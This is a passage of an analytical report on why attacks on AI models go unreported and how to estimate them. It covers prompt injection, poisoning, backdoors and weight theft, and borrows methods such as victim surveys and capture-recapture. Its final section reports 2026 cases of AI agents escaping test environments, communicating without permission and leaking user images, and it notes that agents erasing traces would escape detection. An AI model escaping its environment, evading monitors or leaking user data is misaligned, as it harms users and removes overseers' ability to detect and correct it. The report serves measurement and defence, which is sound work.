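*q* differs so much between kinds of attack that it makes little sense to ask whether a lack of reports is evidence about attacks in general. The next table lists who might notice the effects of each kind without access to the victim's logs. The last column is a rough judgement based on this.

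| Attack | Who else might notice | Weight of a lack of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a public chatbot | Anyone who reads its answers | Strong |
| Evasion to steal money | Whoever loses the money | Moderate |
| Evasion of spam and phishing filters | The people who receive the messages | Weak, because such attacks are too routine to report |
| Prompt injection that does damage | The user, or outsiders whom it affects | Moderate |
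| Prompt injection that quietly copies data | Usually nobody | Weak |
| Poisoning that makes a model worse | Users, but they can't tell the cause | Weak |
| Unused backdoor | Nobody | Almost none |
| Model extraction | Usually nobody | Weak |
| Membership inference | Nobody | Almost none |
| Weight theft to publish or ransom the copy | Everyone, or at least the victim | Strong for publication, moderate for ransom |
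| Weight theft for private use | Nobody, unless the copy turns up | Weak |

Whether a theft becomes known can depend as much on the attacker's purpose as on the technique. When someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama model on an internet forum in March 2023, the leak was public at once because the purpose was to publish them. An intelligence service that copied the same file would have good reason to keep it secret. We can be fairly confident that people seldom publish the stolen weights of leading models, since we would know, but much less confident that nobody has stolen any.

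Prompt injection is similar. An injected instruction that makes an assistant delete a user's files will probably lead to a complaint, and one that forwards a single email to a stranger probably won't. The lack of reported disasters is some evidence that prompt injection has not yet caused many, but hardly any evidence about theft that users don't notice.

These differences also distort comparisons between attacks. Suppose there are 100 evasion attacks with a *q* of 0.1 and 1,000 membership inference attacks with a *q* of 0.001. The public would hear of about ten evasion attacks and one membership inference attack. A company that set its priorities from the published cases would think evasion was ten times as common as membership inference, when it was a tenth as common.

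### How criminologists count unreported crime

Criminologists have long had the same difficulty, since police records include only reported offences. They call unreported offences the "dark figure" of crime and have several ways to estimate their number.

The best-known method of estimating unreported crime is the victim survey. The US government's National Crime Victimization Survey asks more than 200,000 people a year whether they have been victims of various crimes and whether they told the police. In recent years it has found that the police hear of fewer than half of violent crimes. A similar survey of companies would bypass the last two steps of the reporting chain, disclosure and collection, because a company might admit in confidence to an attack that it would never announce.

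A survey can't count attacks that the victims never noticed. People know when someone has robbed them, but a company may not know that someone has copied its model. Surveys also collect mistaken reports, which can outnumber the true ones when attacks are rare. Suppose that attackers hit 1% of companies, that half of the victims know it, and that 2% of the other companies wrongly believe that someone attacked their model. About 2.5% of companies would then report an attack, and four out of five of those reports would be wrong. The survey of 139 practitioners had a milder version of this problem, as most of the 24 positive answers were either about something else or too vague to classify.

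Surveys of financial losses are even less reliable. IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017) mentions that Herley has studied the "shoddy methodology" behind alarming cybercrime figures. A single wrong answer can produce such a figure. If researchers survey 1,000 of a country's million companies and one wrongly claims to have lost €5 million, its answer adds €5 billion to the national estimate.

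Randomised response is a way to make people more honest about embarrassing matters. Each manager privately flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers truthfully on tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether a particular company has been attacked, but if 52% of all the answers are "yes", about 4% of companies have had an attack. The coin flips add a lot of random noise. Even with 1,000 companies, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the true figure could be zero. The method would need far larger samples to be useful for rare attacks.

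Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, looks more promising for extraction. It needs two separate lists of cases. If one has *n*₁ entries, the other has *n*₂ and *m* entries are on both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

In 2014, the British Home Office used a version with several lists to estimate that the country had between 10,000 and 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, although the authorities knew of only 2,744.

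Suppose an AI company's monitors find 60 extraction campaigns, and investigators who infiltrate the market in resold accounts independently find 40. If 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40/12, or 200. The two teams together have found 88 of these and missed 112. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If both teams mainly find the clumsiest campaigns, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes campaigns that neither method could find.

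For this reason we can't use the existing public databases as the two lists. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on press articles, so an incident in one is much more likely to be in the other. A large overlap between them would reflect their shared sources, so we couldn't use it to estimate how many incidents both have missed.

Some tax authorities audit a random sample of tax returns, including those that look normal, to estimate how much people underpay. Raff and colleagues recommend the same method for models. A company has experts thoroughly check a random sample of a model's decisions to estimate the largest share that could be attacks. If the experts check 3,000 payments and find no attack, attacks probably make up less than 0.1% of all payments.

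With a million payments a day, however, 0.1% still allows 1,000 attacks. If 20 of those million payments were fraudulent, the bank would have to check about 139,000 at random to have a 95% chance of catching even one. It can check fewer by sampling more heavily where attacks would be most profitable, such as among large payments that the model only just accepted. Random checks would also have answered the question the phishing study left open, because they include inputs the model was confident about.

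The rate of attacks affects whether a defense is worth using. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the resistant model is worth using only if its loss of accuracy is smaller than *Ap*, where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. A company whose ordinary model is 95% accurate could accept a loss of up to 0.95 percentage points if 1% of inputs were attacks, but less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point if only one input in a million was an attack. Attacks may do far more harm than ordinary errors, which would raise the acceptable loss, but the company would still need an estimate of *p* to calculate it.

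The most direct way to measure part of *q* is to stage attacks and count how many are recognised. A red team could make 50 attempts on a company's models without warning the staff who watch them. If the staff recognised three as attacks, the estimated chance of an attack passing the first three steps would be 6%, and the true value would probably lie between about 1% and 17%. That range is wide, but there is currently no measurement. The results would apply only to attacks like the ones the red team thought of, and the chance of disclosure would still need a separate estimate.

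### What companies found when they looked

In 2026 some AI companies reviewed their agents' past actions, and the number of known incidents rose sharply. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that an outside evaluator would consider a problem. That figure is not necessarily a measure of how much goes unnoticed until somebody checks the logs.

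That is partly right for OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens* reports that the company began investigating after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and that its staff and outside experts were examining log data from earlier in the year. They found more breakouts, though Reuters could not establish how many. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal was also found in a review of old agent runs.

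But Mills's sources say the tens of thousands of incidents came from internal tests as well as real use, and Mills doesn't attribute them to old logs. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The incidents include failed attempts, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The companies do at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of incidents produces a large total. For instance, in an experiment where Claude Opus 5.5 could complete its task only by escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. In 300,000 such runs, that would be 4,500 incidents.

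Some of the discoveries came from outside the companies. Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September that six groups of independent investigators had found OpenAI's agents communicating without permission on more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed. A week later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* added six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. On 25 September the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, according to *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The company disclosed the same day that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

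This looks like a case of one report prompting others. Much of the behaviour had happened months earlier, but it became public within a few weeks because a serious incident had given people a reason to look. Anyone who judged the risk by the number of published cases would have thought that such behaviour went from rare in June to widespread in September.

The episode is good evidence that incidents can sit unnoticed in a company's records. It can't show how often people attack models, because in these cases the models themselves were misbehaving. Attacks and misbehavior also differ in how easy they are to find. OpenAI could search its own agents' transcripts, which recorded each step the agents took. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of known cases, notes that none of the agents in it had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught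 them all. But an agent that had successfully erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

A similar search for attacks on models would be harder. A human attacker usually tries to make each query look ordinary, so the searchers would first need to know what to look for. They could also search only the logs that still existed. If the provider deletes a customer's text after 30 days, a search in September would find none of that customer's text from June.
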